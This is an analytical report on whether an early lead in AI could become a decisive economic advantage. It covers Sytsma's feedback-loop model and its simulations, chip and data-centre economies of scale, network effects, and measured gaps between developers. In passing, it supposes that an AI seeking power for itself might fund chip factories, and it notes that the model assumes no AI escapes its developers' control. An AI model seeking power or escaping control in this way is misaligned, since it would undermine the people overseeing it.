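Sytsma gives illustrative values for a strong flywheel and for a "scaling wall", where leads fade quickly. For the flywheel, both decay rates are 0.2 and both feedbacks are 0.9, so L × Q is 0.81 and a × b is only 0.04. The log gap grows at a rate of 0.9 − 0.2, or 0.7 a year, so it doubles about once a year. For the scaling wall, both decay rates are 0.25, L is 0.05 and Q is 0.1. L × Q is then 0.005, well below the a × b of 0.0625, so the log gap halves in about four years.

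If the leader starts 10% ahead in both technology and deployment, and hardware stays plentiful, its income relative to the follower's changes like this:

| Year | Strong flywheel | Scaling wall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.21 to 1 | 1.21 to 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 1.17 to 1 |
| 2 | 2.2 to 1 | 1.14 to 1 |
| 3 | 4.7 to 1 | 1.12 to 1 |
| 4 | 23 to 1 | 1.10 to 1 |
| 5 | 551 to 1 | 1.08 to 1 |

No real economy could do what the flywheel column does in its last two years, since nobody can build factories that fast.

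### How income can buy a lead in hardware

A leader whose use of AI grows this quickly soon runs short of chips. In the model, this happens when its deployment gap would exceed its hardware gap. The shortage then limits deployment, and the leader learns only from the AI it can run.

This doesn't necessarily help the follower, because a richer leader can also buy more hardware. The extra hardware runs more AI, which improves the technology and raises income again. Sytsma calls this a hardware moat.

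The condition for it comes from the same kind of reasoning. Deployment now equals hardware, so the income gap is x + h. The hardware gap gains I·(x + h) a year and loses c·h, and these balance when h is I·x/(c − I). Technology then gains more than it loses if

L × I > a × (c − I)

This holds when I is smaller than c, as it almost always is in Sytsma's simulations. If I were larger than c, the hardware gap would grow by itself.

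In the strong flywheel case, I is 0.1 and c is 0.2. The left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02, so the lead still grows, but the log gap takes about four and a half years to double instead of one. In a milder case, which Sytsma calls a stable gap, a shortage of hardware reverses the result. All three decay rates are 0.15, L is 0.2, Q is 0.4 and I is 0.05. With plentiful hardware the gap would grow, because 0.08 is more than 0.0225. With scarce hardware it shrinks, because 0.01 is less than 0.015, but it takes about 32 years to halve.

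The hardware loop means that two blocs could have equally good AI and their economies could still diverge. Sytsma gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model appeared to match leading American models in January 2025 at a fraction of the cost. That narrowed the gap in capability without giving China more data centres. Caixin Global's *America Risks an AI Bubble While China Risks Falling Behind* (2026) similarly describes the two countries as about level in AI while China's investment falls behind.

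Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) that extra computing power eventually brings little advantage in capability, which would weaken the loop. Fogelson and colleagues showed that this convergence in capability depends on using a measure with a ceiling. Convergence would also leave part of the hardware advantage intact, because a bloc with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many AI workers, even if each worker is no better than the follower's.

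### What 4,000 simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these rates, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, each time drawing every rate at random and independently of the others, with all values in its range equally likely. Sytsma based the range for b, the decay of deployment, on the spread of smartphones, and the range for c on how long chip factories and data centres take to build. The range for I was 0.003 to 0.1, which means putting 0.3% to 10% of output a year into AI infrastructure. L and Q each ranged from 0 to 1 because there was no evidence to narrow them down.

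The simulations also allowed technology to reinforce itself. The technology feedback (−a in the equations above) ranged from −0.30 to 0.50. When it is negative, copying closes the technology gap unless something else widens it. When it is positive, the leader's better AI speeds up the leader's research by more than copying helps the follower, so the gap widens by itself.

Each leader began with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which outside advantages widened the gaps between it and its rival. At the most generous setting, these advantages could put the leader about seven times ahead in technology by the end of two years. They faded after the head start. Investment responded quickly to productivity in half the runs and slowly in the other half.

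| Head start | Runs that converged (fast, slow investment) | Runs that reached a 100-fold income gap within 20 years (fast, slow investment) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20%, 24% | 46%, 39% |
| 6 months | 20%, 22% | 53%, 45% |
| 12 months | 21%, 20% | 57%, 46% |
| 24 months | 22%, 20% | 62%, 58% |

About a fifth of the runs converged, regardless of the length of the head start. The equations guarantee roughly this result, because the rates determine whether a gap eventually grows or shrinks, while the head start determines only its initial size. With a longer head start, more runs reached a 100-fold gap before the simulation ended. Slow investment mostly delayed the extreme gaps.

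The 100-fold threshold is arbitrary, but lowering it to 50-fold would add only about one percentage point to the share of runs that reach it. To go from equal incomes to a 100-fold gap in 20 years, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. Sytsma's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* found growth advantages of 25 points or more by 2045 for economies in which AI agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce, compared with economies that don't develop such agents. The gap may therefore reach 100-fold only if the follower fails to automate its own research for most of the 20 years.

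Depending on the head start and the speed of investment, between 16% and 38% of runs were diverging but had not reached a 100-fold gap by year 20. On average, the leader in these runs was only 1.3 times as rich as the follower. It had a decisive economic advantage by the model's definition, but the follower would have had decades to change its policies.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% had self-reinforcing technology. The hardware loop drove the gap in another 80 runs, and the development flywheel drove it in only two. If hardware were plentiful and decay rates were in the middle of their ranges, about 85% of the draws for L and Q would meet the flywheel's condition. But as a leader uses more AI, it usually runs short of hardware, and the slower hardware loop takes over.

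The gap also grew faster with self-reinforcing technology. According to Sytsma, the median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with it and 14.5 years without it, and the quickest runs took about three years.

### Trying to stop a leader late

Sytsma then replayed the runs that had reached a 100-fold gap, with the follower acting as soon as the leader became five times as rich. The follower could try denial, restricting the leader's chips and supply chains so that it improves its AI and expands its use more slowly. Or it could try containment, using technical standards, purchasing rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

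| Policy | Extreme gaps averted, with self-reinforcing technology | Extreme gaps averted, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Where strong denial failed, it delayed the 100-fold gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-reinforcing technology and 6.9 years without it.

Strong denial does poorly against self-reinforcing technology largely because of how Sytsma defined the policy. It lowers the technology feedback by only 0.06, while the simulations allowed values as high as 0.50. A leader that starts at 0.50 still has 0.44, so its technology gap, with nothing else affecting it, doubles every 19 months instead of every 17. A policy that severely slowed the leader's research would do better, though the model can't show whether one exists. A separate weakness of the 92.8%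 figure is that it comes from only about 80 runs.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This is plausible when technology reinforces itself, because strong denial averted about 25% of the extreme gaps if it began early, roughly twice as many as if it began at a five-fold gap. The evidence is weaker without self-reinforcement. Strengthening denial from weak to strong tripled its success even when it began at a five-fold gap, and strong denial succeeded about as often at each of the earlier starting points.

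In the model, the follower can also carry out these policies at no cost. In practice, a bloc with a fifth of the leader's income per person might struggle to do so unless it still made something the leader couldn't replace, such as ASML's chipmaking machines.

### How much the ranges decide

Sytsma warns against treating the results as forecasts, and the simulated shares are not probabilities. Sytsma drew the technology feedback evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of runs began with self-reinforcement. Given the other ranges Sytsma chose, all of those runs must diverge. Most of the 80% of runs that diverged therefore did so because of the range chosen for this one number.

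About 78% of the runs with self-reinforcing technology reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of those without it. Someone who accepted the rest of the model but gave self-reinforcement a 10% chance would expect a gap that large about 13% of the time. At a 50% chance, the figure would be about 42%.

The upper limit of 0.50 is itself doubtful. Sytsma took it from Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automation could speed up software progress, then assumed that half of that progress matters for technology as a whole and that a quarter of the extra speed survives copying as a lasting lead. The result is the amount the log gap would widen each year, but the model uses it as the rate at which that gap compounds. The two are the same only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Five years after that point, the leader's technology would be about 33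 times as good if the log gap widened steadily, but about 195,000 times as good if it compounded. Steady widening could still produce an enormous lead if it lasted for 20 years, but software progress would probably slow before then.

The range for learning from use is also generous. With L at 0.5, a leader that gets twice as much labour from AI as its rival improves its technology by about 41% a year relative to the rival's. Half of the runs assume at least that much. At 0.05, the value in the scaling-wall case, the improvement is about 3.5% a year.

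### Catching up may not work this way

In the RAND model, the forces that widen a gap and those that close it both grow in proportion to the log gap, so a lead either grows forever or shrinks toward zero. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up became relatively easier as the gap widened, some leads that grow without limit in the model would level off at a very large size.

Economists have studied this question in ordinary growth. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compare two formulas for how much faster a follower grows because it can copy:

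c × (leader's level ÷ follower's level − 1)

c × (1 − follower's level ÷ leader's level)

Suppose c, the strength of copying, is 2% a year, and the leader's own research makes its productivity grow five percentage points faster than the follower's would without copying. Under the first formula, the benefit of copying keeps rising as the follower falls behind. The gap stops widening when the leader is 3.5 times as productive as the follower, and from then on both grow at the same rate. Under the second formula, the benefit never exceeds 2%, so the follower keeps falling further behind forever. If c were 10%, the gap would level off under either formula.

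Data from 84 countries between 1960 and 1995 fitted the second formula better. Benhabib and Spiegel estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to gain on the United States. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind. By 1995 only four countries were below the threshold, which had risen slightly. Any state competing to lead in AI is far above this schooling threshold. However, access to chips or electricity might create a similar threshold for AI.

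A leader might also be unable to turn its lead into faster progress. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that does its own research and also closes a fixed share of the capability gap each month by copying the leader. Suppose the leader gains 5 points a month on some scale of capability, the follower's own research adds 1 point, and copying closes 10% of the gap. The gap then settles at 40 points, where copying adds the other 4 points a month, so the leader stays ahead indefinitely but doesn't pull further away.

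Gan finds that such a leader could even stop for a while and stay ahead. A follower six months behind would need about 12 months to catch up, because its progress slows as there is less left to copy. These numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not from measurements of how quickly AI developers copy each other.

Followers might instead go through the same acceleration some years later. In *Catch-up growth after AI*, Latham-Proença (2026) imagines that AI raises growth in the richest economies from 2% to 18% a year over 15 years, and that poorer economies get the same boost ten years later. The delay makes the gap about five times as large as it would otherwise be, and then the gap stops widening. Producing a 100-fold gap this way would take a delay of about 29 years.

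Assuming a fixed delay may be too optimistic for the poorest countries. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth after AI*, the essay that accompanies the model, quotes an objection from Rasmus Andersen, who wrote an atlas of AGI and growth, that many countries never finished adopting earlier technologies such as electricity. He adds that those that did catch up often began with low-wage exports, which AI could automate. The essay accepts that its assumption is probably too generous. The objection applies less to a rival that already has its own AI industry and chips.

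### Trade, other countries and war

International trade could also hold a leader back. Acemoglu and Ventura (2002) argue in *The World Income Distribution* that a country that builds up capital faster than others produces more of its own exports, which pushes down their prices and lowers the return on further investment. They estimate that one percentage point of extra growth lowers a country's export prices by about 0.7% relative to its import prices. The RAND model does not include this effect. The effect would be weaker for a leader whose robots could make nearly everything it needed at home, since it would depend less on imports.

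The assumption that AI can fully replace human workers matters less, according to Sytsma. If some work still required people, a lead in AI would take longer to become a lead in income, but a decisive advantage would still be possible.

The model compares income per person, so a large population does not help the follower. A leader four times as rich per person would only match the total output of a follower with four times as many people. Total output may matter more in a contest over armies or factories.

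The model has only two blocs, so no third country can sell chips to the follower or join an alliance against the leader. Its rates stay constant for 20 years unless the follower adopts one of the two policies. Every AI in the model also remains under control, so a leader can't lose its advantage to its own systems.

The blocs in the model also cannot go to war, although a follower that saw the leader outgrowing it would have a reason to strike first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn in *The AGI Rideout Strategy* that if states believe whoever reaches AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, that belief could itself drive a dangerous race.

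## How far economies of scale in chips, computing and factories go

In the RAND model, a richer bloc can keep its lead by buying more hardware. The lead would be harder to close if there were also economies of scale, meaning that the hardware, or the AI that runs on it, got cheaper per unit as the quantity grew. Economists have studied economies of scale mostly in private companies, and their models help show when a market can support several producers rather than only one.

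### Where the savings come from

An AI developer trains a model once and can then sell access to it many times. Suppose training costs $1 billion and each answer costs one cent to produce.

| Answers sold | Training cost per answer | Total cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $1.00 | $1.01 |
| 100 billion | 1 cent | 2 cents |
| 1 trillion | 0.1 cents | 1.1 cents |
| 10 trillion | 0.01 cents | 1.01 cents |

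Spreading a fixed cost over more answers does much more to keep out small developers than to give one large developer an advantage over another. A developer that sells a billion answers can't compete with one that sells a trillion, but going from one trillion to 10 trillion saves less than a tenth of a cent per answer.

The same model can also do many jobs. *Neural Network Effects*, a 2024 article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, lists copy-editing, coding and medical diagnosis as examples. Companies that already own a global cloud business can spread their costs over still more services, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Smaller developers can avoid some fixed costs by renting computers or starting from a model that anyone can download, though they still depend on other people's chips and data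 centres.

Some factories are efficient only when they are very large. A producer's minimum efficient scale is the smallest output at which it reaches its lowest cost per unit. ICLE (2026), a US law and economics research centre, puts the cost of a factory for the most advanced chips at $10–20 billion, and a single machine inside it can cost more than $400 million. The owner has to keep such machines busy, which companies that make chips to order do by serving many customers whose demand peaks at different times (ICLE, 2026). A company can expand beyond the minimum efficient scale by building a second factory, but that alone won't lower its cost per chip.

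Costs can also fall because producers learn from experience. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. The general rule, known as Wright's law, is

C(x) = C₁ · x^(−b)

where C₁ is the cost of the first unit and x is the number made so far. The learning rate, which is the saving from each doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). Wright's 20% corresponds to a b of about 0.32.

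Suppose this rate applied to robots, and one company had built 4,000 while another had built 1,000. The leader's cost per robot would be 36% lower. If each company then built another 10,000, the difference would shrink to about 7%. If the leader instead used its lower costs to win all the new orders and built 10,000 more, the difference would grow to 57%. So a learning curve favours a single producer if the leader can take most of the new business and keep what it learns to itself.

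Learning can also stop lowering costs. The cost of making a transistor, the basic switch in a chip, stopped falling at the 28nm generation of chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*. Epoch AI reports that AI chips still deliver more computing for the money every year, which suggests that the gains now come from better design rather than cheaper transistors.

### How many producers a market can hold

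The traditional way to estimate how many producers a market can support is to divide its size by the minimum efficient scale. A market of $400 billion would have room for 20 companies if each needed sales of $20 billion to be efficient. This method ignores price competition, which can lower prices so far that an efficient company cannot pay its fixed costs.

A simple model includes that effect. Identical companies each choose how much to produce, and buyers always spend the same total, S. With N companies, each has sales of S/N and keeps a fraction 1/N of them after paying its running costs. That leaves S/N² to cover its fixed cost, F. New companies enter until there is nothing left over, so

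N = √(S/F)

Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, take this formula from the economist John Sutton. With revenue of $400 billion, it gives these results:

| Fixed cost of each company | Companies that survive | Price compared with running cost |
|---|---|---|
| $16 billion | 5 | 1.25 times |
| $100 billion | 2 | 2 times |
| $400 billion | 1 | No limit in the model |

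If fixed costs are above $100 billion, a second company would lose money, so the market has room for only one well before fixed costs reach $400 billion. Revenue and fixed costs must cover the same period, such as a year. Because of the square root, a market must become four times as large to support twice as many companies.

Fierce price competition leaves fewer companies in the market. If two companies sell the same thing and undercut each other whenever they can, the price falls to the running cost and neither recovers its fixed cost. Kwoka and White (2000), in *The New Industrial Organization and Small Business*, point out that potential rivals who expect this will not enter. INET thought the AI market looked similar in October 2024, when 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4 and some observers believed the leading developers were barely covering their running costs.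 A price war among many developers is therefore weak evidence that many will survive, because training still has to be paid for.

On the other hand, companies that have already spent the money may be slow to leave. *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries* looked at 31 chemical products and found more producers where sunk costs, which a company can't recover by closing, were high relative to running costs. A chemical plant is worth running as long as it covers its running costs, even if it never repays what it cost to build, and the same may be true of a data centre.

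All this concerns companies that need to make a profit. A government can pay for chip factories that lose money, and an AI that wanted power for itself might do the same, so there could be more rival powers than profitable companies.

### Why a growing market may not admit more rivals

The square-root formula implies that rivals will multiply as the AI market grows. *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (Sutton, 1991), a study of twenty food and drink markets in six countries, explains why this often fails to happen. Technology dictates the fixed cost in some industries, but in others companies choose it, because spending more on advertising or research makes their product more attractive. A larger market makes it worth spending more to be the best, and rivals have to match the spending or lose customers, so fixed costs rise along with the market.

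American brewing, for example, had more than 400 companies in 1947, and the largest four had 21% of the market. Over the next 35 to 40 years, according to Kwoka and White, sales more than doubled, yet about 85% of the companies disappeared and the share of the largest four rose to 87%. The minimum efficient scale grew at most fourfold, while the average size of the top four grew almost ninefold. Kwoka and White think competition in advertising helps explain the difference.

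In Ford and Stern's numerical example, the number of companies rises to just over three as the market grows and then slowly falls. The equations also give the number that an unlimited market would support:

N + 1/N = 2 + γ/2

Here γ measures how steeply the cost of quality rises, and quality means what buyers are willing to pay for the product.

| γ | Cost of doubling quality | Companies in an unlimited market |
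|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times as much | 2.6 |
| 4 | 16 times as much | 3.7 |
| 8 | 256 times as much | 5.8 |

The model requires γ to be above 1, and even at 1 it predicts two companies. Competition in quality can therefore limit an industry to very few companies without reducing it to one. More developers survive if returns to AI research diminish quickly, as Millidge expects, because γ is then high, and fewer survive if producing better AI costs little.

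But in the model, one year's quality doesn't make the next year's research cheaper. An AI that improves itself would make it cheaper, and this is the most obvious way for Sutton's small group to become a single company.

### Chipmaking

The cost of building a leading-edge chip factory has risen exponentially as chips have become denser, and most manufacturers have dropped out. The 2021 article *Intel slipped—and its future now depends on making everyone else's chips* reports that the number of companies at the leading edge fell from more than 20 in 2001 to two. Two large manufacturers, UMC and GlobalFoundries, chose to stop competing there. In *Implications of Technology Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* (2023), Wong and Plummer counted three companies able to make "below 10nm" processors on a commercial scale: TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. The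 2021 article presumably left out Intel because it had fallen behind.

Among these three, TSMC is far ahead. It had a record 72.5% of sales in the market for chips made to order in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9% and the Chinese company SMIC third with 5.4%, according to 蘇's *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (2026).

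In the simple model, a company's margin over its running costs equals its market share. TSMC's gross margin in the third quarter was 66.4% (박, 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*). The match with its market share may be partly luck, because gross margin also counts some fixed costs, but TSMC plainly doesn't price like a company with several equal rivals. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that suppliers noticed the company asserting its bargaining power more openly on its October earnings call.

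The cost of factories doesn't fully explain this. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) forecasts that companies will spend $253 billion on made-to-order chips in 2026. If staying at the leading edge cost each manufacturer $20 billion a year, the formula would allow for three manufacturers of equal size. There are three, but TSMC is larger than the other two. Its greater experience and customers' reluctance to move a complicated design to another factory probably account for some of the difference.

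TSMC's technical lead is less secure than its market share. Intel and Samsung both had products made with 2nm processes on sale in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did. Labels such as "2nm" are partly marketing, and Wong and Plummer warn against comparing them between companies. Still, two rivals with much smaller sales have stayed close enough to compete. When GlobalFoundries withdrew from this competition, one expert told Communications of the ACM that two suppliers would be enough.

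ASML has no competitor in chip-printing machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Its *Annual Report 2025* gives sales of €32.7 billion and research spending of €4.7 billion. If research were its only fixed cost, the formula would leave room for two such companies. But a competitor would also need a network of suppliers, and ASML has 5,100.

ASML's monopoly has not spread to the rest of the industry. It sells machines to TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which helps all three stay in business. A single supplier can therefore preserve competition among its customers, as long as nobody else decides whom it may supply. Export controls already restrict ASML's sales to China, and a state or an alliance can use such controls to turn one company's economies of scale into an advantage over its own rivals.

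### Spending on AI

The companies that build data centres are much closer in size. In May 2026 CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reported that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned almost $700 billion of capital spending for the year, mostly on AI. By October the plans had grown, and Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026) put Amazon's at about $220 billion, Alphabet's at up to $205 billion, Microsoft's at about $170 billion and Meta's at up to $145 billion. Amazon planned to spend only about one and a half times as much as Meta.

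Only part of this spending counts as a fixed cost in the formula, because much of the money goes on computers that serve customers, and a company with fewer customers needs fewer of them. If a company had to spend the full $170 billion a year before serving its first customer, a $400 billion market would have room for only one. If only a tenth of the spending were unavoidable, each company's fixed cost would be $17 billion and the market would support four.

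Training is the clearest example of an unavoidable cost. INET put the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars in 2024 and said many people expected it to exceed a billion within a few years. It also found that the computing power used in leading models had grown 4.1-fold a year. If computing power got no cheaper, two more years at that pace would raise the cost from $300 million in late 2024 to about $5 billion. Failed experiments and researchers' salaries add to this. Even at $5 billion a year, a $400 billion market would have room for eight companies.

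So present training costs don't imply a monopoly. They would have to rise about twentyfold, with revenue unchanged, before a second company became unprofitable. Sutton's argument is a reason to expect the leading companies to keep spending more on training, although revenue would probably rise too.

The companies may not be able to finance such an escalation for long. According to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026), construction has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in. Shares tied to AI fell sharply in November. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), attributed this partly to worries about financing and the returns on AI spending.

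A shortage of funding would make it harder for one company to outspend all the others. It could also reduce the number of competitors, because developers without another profitable business would run out of money first. The effect on competition would then depend heavily on whether the strongest company or a newcomer bought their chips and data centres.

Besides money, AI companies need chips. CNAS reports that they want to expand faster than their suppliers can, and that chip manufacturing is becoming a limit on how fast they can build. While chips are scarce, a company can gain on its rivals only by getting a larger share of the supply. Suppliers such as TSMC have a reason to prevent this, because they can demand more while they have a runner-up to sell to, as Davidson argued about ASML.

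### When robots build the factories

Robots that could build chip factories and data centres would lower the fixed cost of entering these industries. If that cost fell to a tenth and revenue stayed the same, the formula would allow about three times as many producers. But companies that compete on quality might spend the savings on larger training runs and better factories, and the number of rivals would then stay roughly the same.

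Robots might also raise the minimum efficient scale in another sense. A country that wanted to grow without trading would need, besides an efficient factory, every industry required to build another one, including mines, chemical plants and makers of specialised tools. ASML's 5,100 suppliers are only part of that network. The US, China or a group of allies could probably assemble the whole network, but a small country or a company would find it much harder. AI might make this easier by designing machines with fewer kinds of parts.

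New chip factories would still take time to build. McKinsey's *Semiconductor design and manufacturing* estimates that building and equipping one takes 12 to 24 months and bringing it to full capacity takes another 12 to 18, or two to three and a half years in all. If robots cut that total by three-quarters, the process would still take six to ten and a half months. This supports Davidson's point that rivals six months behind in software could catch up while the leader was still building.

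Energy could be an even tighter constraint. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, says in the company's annual report that electricity supply is not projected to grow fast enough to meet the demand implied by today's leading AI models. Since 2018, ASML has cut the energy its most advanced machines use for each pass of a silicon wafer, the disc on which chips are made, by 57%. It hopes to cut it by another 30–40% over the next five to ten years, but an economy that doubled every year would need far larger savings.

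Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. People now use about 20 terawatts. If that doubled every year, the waste heat after six years would be about 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, roughly the heating effect of all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. Solar power would add less heat, since the ground would have absorbed some of the sunlight it uses anyway. Waste heat limits the total energy that everyone can use, so whoever grew fastest would leave less for the others, and rivals that had been growing side by side would have to agree on shares or fight over them.

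## Network effects and the gaps between AI developers so far

Economies of scale lower a large producer's costs, while a network effect makes a product more valuable to each user as more people use it. With a network effect, the biggest supplier can keep growing even if a rival's product is just as good and just as cheap. If AI services worked this way, a small early lead among today's companies could determine which one dominates later.

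### How users attract more users

*Path Dependence*, an essay on economic history, points out that a railway gains more from a track gauge when more of the lines it connects to use it. Economists call this a direct network effect. Platforms have an indirect version, in which phone owners attract app developers, whose apps attract more phone owners. An AI company would benefit in the same way if outside programmers wrote tools that worked only with its models.

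A data loop can also form, in which people's questions and corrections become training data and the improved AI model attracts more people. This is a company-level version of learning from use in the RAND model.

One person's use of a chatbot doesn't directly make it more useful to others, so direct network effects are small. INET judged network effects to be weaker for AI models than for social media, and was more concerned about the data loop and about users not wanting to leave a system they know. Direct effects might grow if people's AI agents start dealing with one another through a standard that only one company supports.

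### How chance can pick the winner

The economist W. Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled two technologies competing for users. The users arrive one at a time, in random order, and each makes a single permanent choice. Half of them naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B, but both technologies improve as they gain users. A user abandons their favourite when

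other technology's lead in users > value of the preference ÷ gain from each extra user

Suppose people choose in turn between two technologies, A and B. Each person gets 10 points from the one they prefer or 6 from the other, plus 1 point for each person already using the one they choose. The preference is worth 4 points, so a lead of five users outweighs it. Until then, everyone picks their favourite, and each new user is equally likely to choose A or B. Once either technology is five users ahead, everyone chooses it from then on. This happens after 25 users on average, and each technology has an even chance of winning. If A starts two users ahead, its chance rises to 70%.

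The winner needn't be the better technology. Suppose B improves by 2 points per user instead of 1. There is a 1 in 32 chance that the first five users all prefer A, and if they do, everyone after them chooses A too. After 100 users, a newcomer gets about half of what B would have offered if those 100 people had chosen B.

Arthur found that taxes and subsidies can't easily undo lock-in, and that people's expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse. In the original example, a subsidy for B of just over 1 point would be enough to get someone who prefers B to choose it when A leads by five users. If A led by 100, the subsidy would have to exceed 96 points.

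The result depends on extra users continuing to add value. If they could never add more than 3 points in total, no lead would outweigh a preference worth 4, and both technologies would survive. The result also depends on the choice being permanent. A company can often send its next request to a different AI, whereas a railway can't easily replace its track.

### The data loop and its threshold

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, model the data loop for four AI companies. Each company's stock of useful data changes according to

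dD/dt = η·Q − μ·D

Here D is the stock of data and Q is how much people use the company's AI. The extraction rate η is how much useful data the company gets from each unit of use, and μ is how quickly old data lose their value. More data improve the model, which increases the company's market share.

They conclude that the outcome depends on the ratio of η to μ. In their simulations, one company began with 10% more data than the others. When the ratio was below about 1.5, this advantage faded and the market stayed evenly divided. Above that, the company gained a monopoly. They therefore recommend making leading companies share feedback data with rivals instead of breaking up the leaders, since the pieces might consolidate again.

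I would not put much weight on the figure of 1.5.

 

Zhang and Zhang set the ratio at 1.2 in their main case so that it would fall below the threshold, without measuring it. Their formula also conflicts with their simulations. It says that a lead grows if

(η·Q ÷ μ·D) × θ(1 − 1/N) × γ(1 − α) > δ

where θ is customers' sensitivity to quality, N is the number of companies, γ(1 − α) is how much extra data improve a model, and δ is a force that is supposed to shrink gaps. When a company's data stock is steady, new data exactly replace what goes stale, so the first term equals 1 and the ratio of η to μ drops out. With the paper's own values, the left side is 1.58 and the right side is 0.6. The formula therefore predicts that leads grow in the very case that the simulations treat as stable. The force δ is odd too, because elsewhere in the model it makes the weaker companies' AI lose value faster,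 which would widen the gap.

The ratio drops out because no company would gain on the others if every company's data became twice as useful. Decay matters more for newcomers. A newcomer that attracted as much use as an established rival would take nearly seven years to accumulate half as much useful data as the rival if μ were 0.1 a year, but only eight months if μ were 1. It would still need a way to attract those users.

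Even in this model, data don't protect a company that stops doing research. When the simulated leader stopped, its market share fell from 25% to almost nothing within three years.

### Do customers switch?

Much of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of competing models. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that new models there attract users quickly and that their use levels off within weeks. Some releases mainly brought in new users, while others took business from competitors. Many apps used several models at once, which users in Arthur's model could not do.

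Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, added data from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and found that the leading models and developers changed often. No model was the favourite for every kind of work, but most firms still relied mainly on one. More firms were using several models than before, though this looked more like experimentation with rivals than a lasting habit.

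Price alone doesn't decide which model users settle on. Demirer and colleagues found that open models, which anyone can download, cost about 90% less than equally capable closed ones. Yet *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, by whoisnnamdi, notes that open models' share of tokens, the word fragments that AI companies charge for, stayed below 30%. Lock-in could explain this, but closed models may also be more reliable or have strengths that benchmarks miss.

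The pattern on OpenRouter then changed quickly. By July 2026, Chinese open models held the top five places by weekly tokens, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with strong lock-in, at least among OpenRouter's customers. They may not be typical, since the marketplace exists to make switching easy, and most people who use Anthropic's Claude don't go through it. Token counts also exaggerate the success of cheap models. A model that handles twice as many tokens as its rival at a tenth of the price per token brings in a fifth of the revenue. Lock-in may be stronger among ordinary chatbot users, especially if the chatbot remembers years of their conversations.

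Falling prices help followers stay in business. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of solving problems from two mathematics tests fell 24.5-fold and 3.2-fold a year. At those rates, a follower could match the leader's performance from six months earlier for between a fifth and just over half of the original cost. Many businesses don't need anything better for routine work. But the leader's costs fall too, so cheaper AI helps followers stay solvent more than it helps them catch up.

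### How far apart the developers are

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The table uses this rate to convert gaps between scores that Epoch AI listed in May 2026 into rough gaps in time.

| Developer and model | Score | Months behind OpenAI |
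|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 0 |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 2.7 |
| Meta, Muse Spark | 155.1 | 3.6 |
| Moonshot (China), Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 6.6 |

In November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. No American company had a commanding lead, and the uncertainty ranges of the American models overlap, so even their order is unclear. Whether a lead of two or three months matters depends on what a company could do with it. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a 70-day lead would be more than enough for a company that could disable its rivals within a month.

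Open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up when the closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model has to score higher outright, the lag is six months. For specific skills, the lag is six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in a test of furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI institute put the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months.

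The four-month figure may be too low, because developers can tune their models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public tests with private ones and finds that the gap is almost twice as large on the private ones.

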